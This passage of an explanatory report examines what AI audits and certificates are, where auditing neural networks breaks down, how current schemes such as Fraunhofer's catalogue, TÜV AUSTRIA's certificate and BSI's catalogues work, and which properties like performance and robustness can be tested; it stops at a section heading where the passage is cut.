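# What is still missing for auditing and certifying AI systems: foundations, trustworthiness indicators and shared test infrastructure

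## What is an AI audit, and what must exist before one can be trusted?

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, to reach a reasoned judgement on how far it meets stated criteria. Banks, hospitals, employers and police forces use AI systems in decisions about people who can seldom inspect the software themselves, and an audit is one way for somebody competent to do so on their behalf. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, argues that whoever releases an AI system should have to prove that it performs as claimed, and keep proving it throughout the system's life.

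Testing bodies have long done this kind of work for boilers, lifts and helmets, using agreed criteria, measuring methods and test equipment that took decades to build. For many properties of AI systems, these do not yet exist.

### Tests, audits, certificates and accreditation

The vocabulary of AI auditing comes from product safety. The reference text is *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. Conformity assessment, the umbrella term, means showing that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified requirements.

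A test determines one or more characteristics of an object by a fixed procedure. For example, a laboratory may drop a helmet and measure its acceleration, but the measurement alone does not show whether the helmet is good enough. In an audit, the auditor collects relevant information, which may include test results, documents and records, and evaluates it against requirements. According to ISO/IEC, the requirements must exist before the audit begins, because otherwise the auditor cannot know what information to look for.

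If the object meets the requirements, its maker can issue a declaration saying so, or an independent body can issue a certificate. ISO/IEC count a consultant's work as the maker's own if the maker controls it, so the result is still a declaration. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certification body is competent and impartial and works consistently. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment*, ISO does not certify anyone itself, so companies have to go to an outside body.

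In EU law, a notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out legally required assessments. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law it covers.

After issuing a certificate, the certification body may repeat some of its checks, a practice called surveillance. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirements. Even a valid certificate provides only assurance and is not, by itself, a legal guarantee.

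Auditability is whether anyone can audit a given system at all. It depends on the system's design, the records its makers keep and the methods available. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish it from explainability in *Can AI be Auditable?*. A system whose decisions nobody can explain may still be auditable to a degree if outsiders can access its logs, data and documentation.

### Examining a product and examining an organisation

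*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes product certification from management system certification. A management system is the way an organisation runs its business to reach its objectives. ISO 9001 sets requirements for managing quality, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets them for managing AI. A company can hold a management system certificate and still ship a model that performs badly, because the auditor checks that the company has sensible procedures and follows them, but sets no limit on the model's errors.

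Research on AI auditing makes a similar distinction between audits that probe a system's outputs for different inputs and audits that examine how the developer governs its work. A well-known output audit examined COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker kept the formula secret. Journalists at ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants later did, and reported in 2016 that among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. The company disputed the charge of bias. ProPublica needed nobody's permission, which is the main advantage of auditing outputs. But no agreed criterion specified beforehand which error rates had to match across groups, so the audit could not settle the dispute it raised. An audit of governance can show why such errors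 arise and get past the developer's checks, but it requires the developer's cooperation.

Audits also differ in who performs them. Internal auditors work for the company, can see source code and training data, and can have faults repaired before release. The public has little trust in their findings, partly because companies rarely publish them, as Verma and colleagues note. External auditors are more credible but often have less access. If they start only after release, harm may spread while they work.

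### The chain from a claim to a certificate

A sound audit needs eight things, and each depends on those before it. The table illustrates them with a bicycle helmet, based on the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* for manufacturers and importers.

| Link | What it supplies | A bicycle helmet sold in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the product does, for whom and in which conditions | It protects a rider's head in falls and crashes |
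| Criterion | The property that must hold | It significantly reduces the force on the head when it hits a hard surface |
| Measurement | A quantity that stands for the property | Peak acceleration inside a dummy head, in multiples of gravity (g) |
| Test procedure and material | A repeatable way to get the number | At least eight helmets per size, dropped on three shapes of anvil |
| Threshold | The line between pass and fail | 300 g, for every drop |
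| Evidence | Records that others can check | Test records, which the maker keeps for at least three years |
| Judgement | A decision by someone competent and independent | The maker or importer decides; for children's helmets, on tests by an outside laboratory |
| Consequence | What follows from the result | A pass supports the label; selling a helmet that fails breaks the law |

The procedure leaves little to the laboratory's judgment. Before the drops, the laboratory keeps two helmets at room temperature, two at about −15 °C, two at about 50 °C and two under water, each for at least four hours. It must then test each heated, cooled or soaked helmet within two minutes. It drops four helmets four times each, twice onto a flat anvil from about two metres and twice onto a rounded one from about 1.2 metres, with the points of impact at least 120 millimetres apart. It drops the other four once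 each onto a kerb-shaped anvil, for a total of twenty drops per size. The laboratory also checks its equipment before and after each series.

Twenty drops cannot cover every accident, so the Commission tests for the worst case. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a helmet fails the standard if it fails a test under any permitted combination of impact site, anvil, order of blows and conditioning.

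Helmets made for children face stricter testing requirements in the United States than those made for adults. The label on an adult helmet is only a declaration by the manufacturer in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, although the American rules call it certification. Carnahan and Phelps regard declarations as suitable where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls work well. For children's helmets, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) also requires testing by an outside laboratory, as listed in its *Rules Requiring Third Party Testing*. CPSC's *Lab Accreditation* requires that laboratory to hold independent accreditation. CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance* calls for new tests after a material change to the product and periodic tests during continuous manufacture.

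Even this criterion may need revision. Peak acceleration in a straight drop measures only part of what injures a brain, because a rider who hits the road at an angle also suffers a sharp rotation of the head. A helmet could therefore pass every straight-drop test without being shown to protect against that rotation. *Helmets for cyclists* (2023), a European draft standard published by Slovenia's standards institute, SIST, keeps the straight drop with a limit of 250 g and adds an oblique drop with a limit of 35 radians per second on the head's rotation. Specialists would call the adequacy of the straight drop alone a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure.

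### The life cycle of an AI system

*Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed German account of where AI departs from this pattern. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the association of the TÜV testing companies and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin produced this white paper after a workshop in October 2021. It deals with neural networks, which are programs made of many simple, connected processing elements. Their behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

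One of the cases at the workshop was a phone app that looks for skin cancer in photographs, and such an app illustrates the stages well. In planning, the developer decides who will use it, on which phones, and what it should do with an unclear picture. The developer then collects data, in this case photographs that each have a diagnosis attached. In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its answers fit those diagnoses. For evaluation, the developer uses photographs that played no part in training, to check whether the network works on new cases or has only fitted the old ones. If the results are good enough, the app goes into operation as part of a larger piece of software and a medical routine, with patients and cameras that may differ from those in the data.

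A fault can arise at any of these stages but appear only at a later one, so an auditor who sees only the finished app is unlikely to trace it to its origin.

### Where the chain breaks for a neural network

Berghoff and colleagues name three difficulties that set AI systems apart from classical software: the number of possible inputs is enormous, their behaviour depends strongly on the training data, and people cannot interpret their internal structure.

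A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. That allows 256^150,528 different pictures, a number with more than 360,000 digits. Most of them are meaningless noise, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber any test set. A helmet can also hit the road in endlessly many ways, but foam and plastic behave regularly. A helmet that survives a blow at one spot will very probably survive one a few millimetres away, and an engineer can guess where it is weakest. There is no such assurance with neural networks. In one attack that the white paper describes, a sticker on the road leads a car's recognition system to misread a stop marking. A face or fingerprint system can show a very low rate of false acceptances in ordinary tests and still be open to an attacker who crafts the input. There is no agreed set of tests for these cases.

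The training data matter because the app learns its rules from them. If nearly all the photographs show light skin, the app may fail on dark skin even if its code is correct. An attacker can cause similar failures deliberately by adding manipulated examples to the data. Evaluation may not reveal either fault, because test photographs from the same source are likely to share the gap. An audit of the app must therefore also examine its training data, which the developer may have bought from someone else or may refuse to show.

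Inspecting the parameters of a large neural network does not reveal faults the way cutting open a broken helmet reveals a crack, so it is very hard to find a malfunction or an attack and repair the damage. Small networks can be an exception. Researchers in Austria and the United States built a lane-keeping system whose steering network has only 19 neurons, and they could identify what each one contributed to a decision. However, the steering network gets its input from a conventional image-processing network, so only part of the system can be interpreted this way.

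Each difficulty would be easier to handle without the others. Engineers can get by with few tests when they understand a mechanism, and exhaustive testing would make up for not understanding it, but an auditor of a large network has neither the understanding nor the exhaustive tests.

Other links in the chain are weak for less mathematical reasons. A claim depends on the product's purpose. A helmet has a clear purpose, but EU law describes a general-purpose AI model as capable of "a wide range of distinct tasks" (European Commission, *Article 3*), so there is no single claim to check. Setting a threshold requires a choice between harms, such as missed melanomas and needless biopsies, and laboratory measurements can't determine how many of each are tolerable.

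It is also unclear how long an audit result stays valid. A helmet model stays the same until its maker knowingly changes the foam. A developer can update an AI system at any time, and retraining may alter all its parameters at once. The EU definition of a substantial modification depends largely on whether an unplanned change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, but often only a new test could show whether the change affects compliance.

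### Trustworthiness and trust

Trustworthiness is a property of a system, while trust is an attitude people take towards it. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, add a step between the two, in which a person forms a perception of the system's actual trustworthiness from whatever cues are available. Trust, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to what the system does, follows from that perception. Trust is also distinct from behaviour. For example, a doctor may rely on a program she distrusts because she has no time to do otherwise.

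People who overrate a system stop watching it closely, and people who underrate it throw away good results. A certificate is one of the cues people use to judge a system. In the theoretical model of Schlicker and colleagues, one party's assessment passes to others, for example from the certifier to the hospital and then to the patient. A certificate based on little evidence could therefore still raise trust, and would then do harm. For this reason, surveys of how much people trust an AI system cannot replace an examination of the system.

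### Technical, organisational and legal gaps

The missing foundations fall into three groups, according to who would have to supply them. Verma and colleagues use four because they list instruments and methods separately, but for most purposes those belong with the technical gaps.

The technical gaps, which researchers and laboratories must fill, include a lack of agreed measures, test methods, test material and ways to look inside a model. Berghoff and colleagues wrote in 2022 that requirements, methods and tools for auditing AI were "largely missing so far". They proposed a matrix for tracking progress by property and stage, and thought that breakthroughs allowing full auditability were unlikely in the near future. Their survey covers security and safety but not bias, data privacy or human oversight, so it describes only part of the gap.

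Some gaps are organisational. Many developers see documenting their data and model training as slow, optional work, and some cite trade secrets to deny auditors access to models and data. Auditors lack common training and recognised qualifications. Better science would not fix any of these problems, but companies could start keeping proper records now.

Legal gaps concern who must submit to an audit, what auditors may see, and what happens after a bad result. Verma and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act makes external audits compulsory only for certain high-risk systems, and that independent auditors have little protection against lawsuits. Some of these gaps follow from the technical ones, since a standards committee can hardly set a threshold for a property nobody knows how to measure. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged in the recitals of their *Digital Omnibus on AI*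 (2026), a law amending the AI Act, that the standards and the national arrangements for conformity assessment were both late.

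## What have the audits and certificates issued so far shown?

Auditors of AI systems have mostly found faults that careful developers could have found themselves, such as test data that overlap with the training data, groups of people missing from the data, and an intended use that nobody has defined precisely. Finding such faults is useful, and developers can repair many of them. There is much less evidence that systems that pass an audit work better than unaudited ones. Most accounts of these audits also come from the organisations that wrote the criteria or sell the certificates.

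### How a criteria catalogue works

Many AI audits follow a criteria catalogue, which lists requirements and the evidence expected for each. Later schemes have drawn on the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, translated from a 2021 German text. It is written for both developers and auditors, and divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

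The assessor first profiles the application, covering what it does, where it will run and how it is built. The assessor then does a protection requirements analysis, which estimates how much harm a failure could do in each dimension. Fairness needs a lot of protection in a program that sorts job applications, because unfair results could keep people from getting jobs. It hardly matters in a program that inspects car bodies, where reliability matters a great deal.

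Each dimension contains one or more risk areas. Reliability has five: performance in ordinary cases, robustness, catching errors at the level of the model, estimating uncertainty, and controlling changes over time. In each area, the assessor analyses the risks, sets objectives for the specific application, and chooses criteria for deciding whether the developer has met them. In the hiring example, the risk might be that the program rejects too many older applicants. The objective would be similar treatment of all age groups, and the criterion could be a maximum difference between their rejection rates.

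The developer documents the measures taken to meet the criteria. The catalogue groups these by whether they apply to the data, the AI component, the surrounding software or operation. The assessor judges each risk area, summarises each dimension, and then considers all the dimensions together. This last step is necessary because the dimensions can conflict. For example, an employer that records applicants' ethnic origin can test for discrimination, but then holds sensitive personal data.

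An assessor who works through such a list is unlikely to overlook a whole property, but the list doesn't set numerical thresholds. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that quality criteria depend heavily on the context of use, and that suitable measures depend on the technology. The people who apply the catalogue must therefore decide for themselves, for example, how large a difference in rejection rates they will accept.

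### An emotion-recognition system, assessed twice

One published application of the catalogue concerns RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer. A visitor watches a film while a webcam records their face. A program called EmoPy estimates the visitor's emotion, and the estimate determines how the film continues. The risk in a gallery is low, but the EU's AI Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk. Since February 2025, it has also prohibited the technique at work and in education, except for medical or safety purposes.

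*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) describes a first attempt at an assessment, in which researchers had difficulty finding a suitable system. The program they assessed, EmoPy, fell short in the dimensions they examined closely. Nobody was developing it any more, so the researchers could list its faults but not fix them.

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt EmoPy's neural network from its documentation, improved it and assessed it again. They examined only reliability and fairness. Other dimensions also carried medium risk, but they had no time to assess them, which suggests that a full assessment takes considerable work even for a tiny model. They call the result self-certification, but in ISO/IEC's vocabulary it is a declaration, because they assessed their own system.

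| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | about 1,700 | over 300,000 |
| Original images | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Demographic labels | none at first | gender, race and age group |
| Accuracy over four emotions | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

EmoPy's documentation gave its accuracy but not its confidence, which is the probability the network assigns to the answer it chooses. When the researchers ran the rebuilt network, its confidence was about 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it spread probability evenly over four emotions. Its entropy, which measures this spread, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. The network therefore gave all four emotions almost equal probability, even when its answer was right. Autischer and colleagues conclude that an auditor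 who reads only documents can miss a serious problem.

This is a good reason to run the model, but the low confidence in this example may partly reflect how the researchers converted the old network's outputs. The network was trained with cosine proximity, an objective that rewards outputs for pointing in the right direction and ignores their size, so nothing in the training forced them to behave like probabilities.

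A network's confidence should match its accuracy. The improved version was 78.7% confident in its answers but right only 68.19% of the time. If both figures are averages over the same pictures, the network is overconfident by about ten percentage points. The researchers nevertheless count the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability.

The fourteen-point gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the two figures come from different sets of pictures. Before training and testing the improved version, the researchers added a third collection of faces and halved the number of calm faces. Some of the gain could come from easier pictures. The paper does not explain why the pass mark was 60%.

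The main achievement on fairness was making a test possible. The original images had no demographic information, so the researchers used the existing FairFace software to estimate each person's race, gender and age. White people dominated the data. The improved version was right for 69.78% of female and 66.22% of male faces. Its accuracy was nearly 70% for white people, 67% for Asian people and 62% for African-American people. The researchers judged these gaps acceptable but did not state how large a gap would be unacceptable. The figures also depend on FairFace's estimates being correct.

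Accuracy was only 45.61% for people aged 70 and over. Autischer and colleagues could not find more pictures of old people, and argued that this group is not the installation's main audience. They added that a developer would have to fix this before certification for other uses. They still judged the gaps to be within acceptable bounds in all tested categories and passed the system on fairness. An outside auditor might well have attached a condition to that pass, such as restricting the approved use to younger visitors.

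The exercise improved the system and produced documentation that the original had lacked. However, the exercise could not show compliance with the AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and applying it does not replace the conformity assessment that the Act requires.

### TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing company, sells a certificate for AI systems. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presents the catalogue behind it, which the company developed with the Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg, a research centre. At first the partners accepted only low-criticality applications of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as the diagnosed photographs used to train the skin-cancer app.

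The company has since dropped one of these limits. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Trusted AI* (October 2023) presented the scheme for risky and safety-critical applications. Certification still covers only supervised learning, with other kinds to follow, according to *Solution*, the company's current description of the service. The company started with supervised learning because such systems have clearly defined tasks. This restriction excludes general-purpose chatbots, whose training goes well beyond labelled examples.

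The procedure begins with the catalogue of requirements. Auditors then read documents, interview staff, and inspect the machine-learning components and the protection against manipulation. If the system passes, the company issues a certificate, checks the system every year and recertifies it after three years. The catalogue has 56 categories: 21 on secure software development, 12 on the data, the model and their documentation, 9 on ethics and 14 on data protection. Much of the work is therefore similar to the software and data protection audits that auditors already know how to do.

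The central idea for the remaining part is functional trustworthiness, which *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, by Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, describes in three steps. First, the developer defines the application domain statistically. For a skin-cancer app, this would mean stating which patients, cameras and kinds of lesion will occur, and how often. The developer then sets a minimum performance that depends on the risk. Finally, testers draw new data from the domain and measure whether the system reaches the minimum. If the sample is random, they can calculate how far the measured error rate is likely to be from the true one. The result holds only for the domain as defined, so testing an app on clinic photographs shows little about how it performs on blurred pictures taken in a bathroom.

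This is closer to the helmet test than a document review is. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), the partners called theirs the only certificate on the market covering the quality of the finished product as well as the development process. They also reported from a number of pilot projects that even advanced developers reach the limits of their abilities when implementing and documenting these principles in a form an auditor can certify.

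Schweighofer and colleagues list four faults that such audits commonly uncover:

- Data leakage, where information from the test data has slipped into training. If photographs of the same mole are in both sets, for example, the network can score well by recognising the mole.
- Poorly defined application domains, which leave open what the test result applies to.
- Biases that the developers had overlooked.
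- Missing controls for drift, the gradual change in incoming data after release. A new phone camera can be enough to cause it.

The first two are particularly serious for an auditor because they undermine the developer's test results. An auditor who accepted those results without checking how the developer obtained them would miss both.

Outsiders can't easily judge how often these faults occur or how many systems fail. TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of the three partners, announced in September 2026 that it had applied the method in numerous projects. The announcement, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), names no certified system and gives no figures. In it, TRUSTIFAI's managing director, Michael Weberberger, says that the necessary methods, tests and certifications for AI are already available. That may be fair for a narrow classifier in a well-defined domain, but it goes too far for AI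 in general, since the scheme's scope excludes most of the field. TRUSTIFAI also helps clients prepare for certification by TÜV AUSTRIA, one of its owners, which raises a question of independence.

### Linking requirements to technical tests

Laws and standards require AI systems to be robust or transparent, but rarely specify which of the many available methods an auditor should use to check. *AI Assessment in Practice*, which Forster, Schilling and colleagues presented at the SAIA 2024 symposium on AI assessment, describes a scheme from a Swiss project that tried to close this gap. They developed the scheme with the certification company CertX. They analysed 38 laws, standards and guidelines, including the Fraunhofer catalogue, and evaluated 95 technical methods for examining models.

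The scheme consists of objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance", which can be a process, a document or a technical method. One objective requires the applicant to define metrics for performance and reliability. To comply, the applicant chooses suitable metrics for each task, states the expected performance on the training, validation and test data, and justifies the choice. An auditor can check all of this, but the objective sets no minimum, so a company could satisfy it by stating a low expected performance.

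In the 2024 version, the scheme had 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Sixty-two of the objectives covered human oversight and two covered safety, while fairness and data privacy had not yet been added. Since an earlier version, the number of reliability objectives had fallen from 44 to 36, and their means of compliance from 156 to 105. Transparency kept its 29 objectives, but its means of compliance fell from 100 to 53. Revisions of this size are normal during development, but assessments under successive versions would not be directly comparable.

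Forster and colleagues tried out the methods on real use cases. *Towards the Certification of AI based Systems* (Denzel, 2024) had already worked through one example for reliability and transparency. Forster and colleagues also note that software packages for testing models have largely developed separately from regulation, so it is not entirely clear whether they are suitable for showing compliance.

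Some academic audits examine data sets and models built for research. *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* (Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues, 2025) presents a dashboard that shows several properties side by side, including fairness, explainability, robustness and sustainability. For the credit case, the researchers trained their own models on German Credit, a research data set. This can show that the measurements work, but not how any bank's system treats its customers.

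Their second case used more than 16,000 English-language news articles about the war in Ukraine, published between February and September 2022. The researchers joined all the articles from each outlet into one text, converted the texts into numerical form and calculated how similar they were in meaning. They expected Russian and Ukrainian outlets to differ strongly, and found that they did for most events. They treat a strong deviation from other outlets as a possible sign that a source is untrustworthy. This inference is doubtful because the calculation measures only agreement between outlets, so an outlet that correctly reported what all the others got wrong would also deviate strongly.

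### BSI's catalogues and the assurance report

BSI, Germany's information security office, has adopted an approach from accounting. Its AIC4 catalogue sets criteria for cloud-based AI services and complements C5, its catalogue for general cloud security. Under C5, an auditor examines the provider against the criteria and writes a report that customers can request, but the provider receives no seal.

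The method is based on ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than past financial statements. The standard allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and then states a positive opinion, for example that the provider's controls met the criteria in all important respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the controls fell short. A C5 report can cover either the design of the controls on a given date or their operation over a period of months.

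The level of assurance describes how thoroughly the auditor checked, so, as with a management system certificate, the AI system itself may still perform badly. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* explains that an audit report does not necessarily mean that a service's robustness, data quality or bias are appropriate for a given application. Customers have to read the report, assess the remaining risks for their own use and bear those risks. A small clinic probably lacks the staff for such an assessment, though a large bank may have them.

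BSI later wrote catalogues for particular sectors. One covers generative AI in public administration, as usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* reports. Another covers finance and has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, according to d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*. An opening questionnaire adapts the assessment to the system, and a bank can either assess itself or bring in an outside auditor, as a summary by the consultancy iason explains. Two banks could therefore both report that they had applied the BSI catalogue even if only one had brought in an outside auditor. BSI has a separate catalogue, QUAIDAL, for the quality of training data.

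In July 2026, BSI published a draft of a more general framework, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), and accepted comments on it until 31 August. The German security consultancy usd describes the draft in *A5* (2026). It is for providers and operators of AI systems and the people who oversee them, and its audit method again follows C5 and ISAE 3000. The first criteria form a baseline module that applies to every technology and use.

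A common baseline should make reports easier to compare and spare companies from answering the same questions under several schemes. But it can hardly contain the thresholds that matter most. For example, a module that has to fit both a skin-cancer app and a chatbot for tax questions can require the provider to set and test an error limit, but the limit itself must come from additional modules or from the customer.

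### The TÜV programme for 2027

On 26 November 2026, the German TÜV organisations announced that their first joint AI certification programme would enter regular operation in 2027. They had tested it with three partners: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The TÜV AI.Lab, founded in 2023, developed the procedures.

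*TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) describes three certifications that companies can choose from. The AI Core Check covers basic requirements for quality and safety in systems outside the high-risk category. For AI Risk Coverage, auditors assess the risks of a specific use and check how the provider limits them by reviewing documents and visiting sites. For AI Assurance, they also test selected properties of the system, such as its resistance to unexpected inputs.

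In this description, only AI Assurance includes technical tests of the system's properties. A hospital that buys a product with a TÜV certificate would therefore need to know which of the three its maker obtained, and which properties the auditors selected. Experience from the pilots was still to feed into the final criteria, so the programme had a launch date before its requirements were final. Hesse's account includes no findings from the pilots.

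In November 2025, the German project MISSION KI presented a voluntary quality standard and an online testing portal for AI systems below the high-risk threshold, as VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) reports. TÜV SÜD, one of the large TÜV companies, offers a voluntary certificate that helps manufacturers prepare for the AI Act. According to the company's announcement on PresseBox, the certificate does not replace the EU declaration of conformity or entitle a manufacturer to use the CE mark.

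### Do certified systems work better?

To answer this, researchers would have to compare error rates or incidents in use between certified systems and similar uncertified ones. None of the cases above includes such a comparison. Even if certified systems did better, certification might not be the reason, because careful developers are more likely to volunteer for an audit. Researchers would have to account for this, for example by measuring the same systems before and after their first audit.

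The emotion-recognition case comes closest to a before-and-after measurement, but it covers only one system, the same people improved and judged it, and the test pictures changed between the two tests. TÜV AUSTRIA's list of common faults is better evidence that audits can find real problems, because data leakage would inflate a developer's results no matter who reported it. However, TÜV AUSTRIA sells audits, and its list does not show whether the systems performed better after developers fixed the faults.

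Hesse reports on a representative survey of 1,009 people for TÜV-Verband, in which 73% considered voluntary certification and quality seals from independent bodies important. About 55% trusted independent testing organisations most to check safety, while 6% trusted the manufacturers most. The survey measures demand for checks, and most respondents could not know how well the existing ones work.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) reviewed existing schemes and found that none met all of its conditions for trustworthy assurance. These include results that buyers can compare across systems, evaluation of the product as people use it, and an evaluator with no conflict of interest with the AI industry. The conditions naturally favour the framework that the paper itself proposes. Even so, any study of whether certification works would need comparable results. Certification bodies could start by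 publishing which systems they examined, which version of the criteria they used, what they measured and how many applicants failed.

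## Which properties of an AI system can be tested, and which cannot yet?

Auditors can measure how well an AI system performs under specified conditions, and they can examine its documentation and risk management with methods they already use for other software. Robustness, security, safety and interpretability are much harder to test. Auditors can often show that a system fails in these areas, but they can seldom rule out failure.

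### The certification readiness matrix

The matrix that Berghoff and colleagues proposed in 2022 was an attempt to map what auditors can and cannot do. Its rows are the stages of the life cycle, plus the organisation, use case and physical surroundings in which the system works. Its columns are seven properties:

- Security: resistance to deliberate attacks, such as manipulated inputs or poisoned training data.
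- Safety: protection of people, organisations and property from harm.
- Performance: results on the measures that suit the task.
- Robustness: coping with natural variation in the inputs, including situations that training did not cover.
- Interpretability: whether people can understand how the system reaches a decision.
- Traceability: whether records show how the developers designed, trained and ran the system.
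- Risk management: identifying, ranking and reducing risks.

Each cell gets a score from 0 (no auditability) to 10 (full auditability). Traceability, risk management and, in part, performance scored highest, because auditors can adapt existing methods to them. Most of the remaining work concerned the other four.

The scores have a weak basis. Berghoff and colleagues set them by intuition and experience, and warned readers not to overrate them. They scored the applications described in ten workshop talks and kept the highest score for each cell of the matrix. No talk covered every property, and the speakers had not seen the matrix because it did not exist until after the workshop.

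Keeping only the highest score for each property makes the state of the art look better than it is. If one system scores 8 for interpretability and 2 for robustness, and another scores the reverse, the combined matrix would show 8 for both properties, although neither system could pass an audit of both. One of the ten talks was about the lane-keeping network with 19 neurons, which is far easier to interpret than the networks in most products. A certifier needs all the relevant properties in the same system, so that system's lowest score would be a better guide.

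Berghoff and colleagues planned to publish scoring rules within a year. In June 2023, von Twickel presented an extended matrix on behalf of BSI in *Towards Secure AI Systems*. It added dimensions for the conditions of each use and the progress of research, but still had no scoring rules. BSI's overview *Artificial Intelligence* mentions publications from as late as 2025, but the only ones it lists from the workshop series are the white papers of 2021 and 2022. The partners therefore seem never to have published the rules.

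Two papers from other groups set explicit scoring rules, but neither measures how far an auditor could examine a property such as robustness in a particular system. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) rates assurance frameworks on 22 yes-or-no questions and gives no credit for continuous auditing unless the framework collects data continuously. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) provides a matrix with four maturity levels, from lagging to industry-leading, for each stage of the life cycle.

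### Performance under stated conditions

BSI tried out its requirements on a traffic-sign assistant, a program that names the sign in an image from a car's front camera. On a standard set of German traffic signs, the program was right more than 99% of the time. One requirement was that its performance stay within the permitted worst-case error, which the auditors specified in two ways, as von Twickel describes:

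| Condition | Images tested | Correct | Accuracy | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 2,580 | 2,031 | 78.72% | above 90% |
| Deliberate attack on the image | 2,580 | 552 | 21.40% | above 90% |

The program failed both tests. If the images were a random sample, the true accuracy in this kind of rain is probably within about 1.6 percentage points of the measured one, so chance does not explain the failure. It is less clear whether the figure applies to heavy rain in general, because accuracy could differ in other kinds of heavy rain.

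The program passed a requirement that its training, test and evaluation data be independent. The auditors saw in the source code that the developers had divided the images into three sets, and the sets looked independent. This check does not rule out data leakage, because two photographs of the same sign could still be in different sets.

BSI chose this example mainly because the tests were feasible. The assistant also has no direct control over the car. Auditing a program that steers or brakes would probably be harder.

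### Robustness at one point and robustness of a system

Robustness is easiest to prove for one input at a time. A classifier f is pointwise robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ within a distance ε of x. For photographs, the distance is often the largest change to any single colour value. If each colour value has 256 levels and ε = 2, a skin-cancer app is robust at a photograph if its answer stays the same whenever no colour value changes by more than two levels.

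Such a proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but they all look almost the same. Within the proof, each of the 150,528 colour values in a small photograph can take at most five of the 256 levels, so the proof covers only about one in 10^257,000 of all possible pictures of that size. Proofs for a million photographs would barely increase that share. Most of the pictures left out are meaningless noise, but a second photograph of the same mole, taken a moment later from a slightly different angle, would probably be left out too.

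An auditor can't demand pointwise robustness at every possible input, because an app that met this demand would give every patient the same diagnosis. A series of changes, each no larger than ε, can turn a picture that the app calls harmless into one that it calls cancerous. If the answer stayed the same at every step, both pictures would get the same answer. A definition of robustness for the whole system would therefore have to state where failure is acceptable. In the first white paper from the German workshop series, Berghoff and colleagues (2021) noted that a clear formal definition of system robustness was missing. Proving the property for all future inputs is also infeasible in most practical applications.

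Statistics can support a weaker claim. If a proof of robustness succeeds for each of 1,000 photographs drawn at random from a clinic's patients, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would succeed for at least 99.7% of photographs from the same source. This no longer holds if the clinic buys a different camera, and an attacker will look for the remaining 0.3%. Robustness also does not show that the answers are correct, because an app that called every mole harmless would be perfectly robust.

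For natural changes such as fog or blur, auditors rely on tests instead. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) say in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that a robustness claim must specify the system or component, the behaviour it must maintain and the conditions. For example, a claim might be that an image classifier stays above a given accuracy when its images contain random noise of a given strength. Evidence that a system withstands noise does not show that it also withstands fog. Results are hard to compare because studies apply different changes at different severities, use different data and set different pass criteria.

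Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 publications and derived 43 requirements that any framework for robustness audits should support. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed with the requirements in about 81% of the 5,504 ratings, and their comments led to a 44th requirement, on components and services from outside suppliers. Practitioners seem to find the list sensible, but nobody has yet evaluated it in real audits. It also covers only what auditors need to specify and doesn't include the tests themselves.

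### What verification can prove about a neural network

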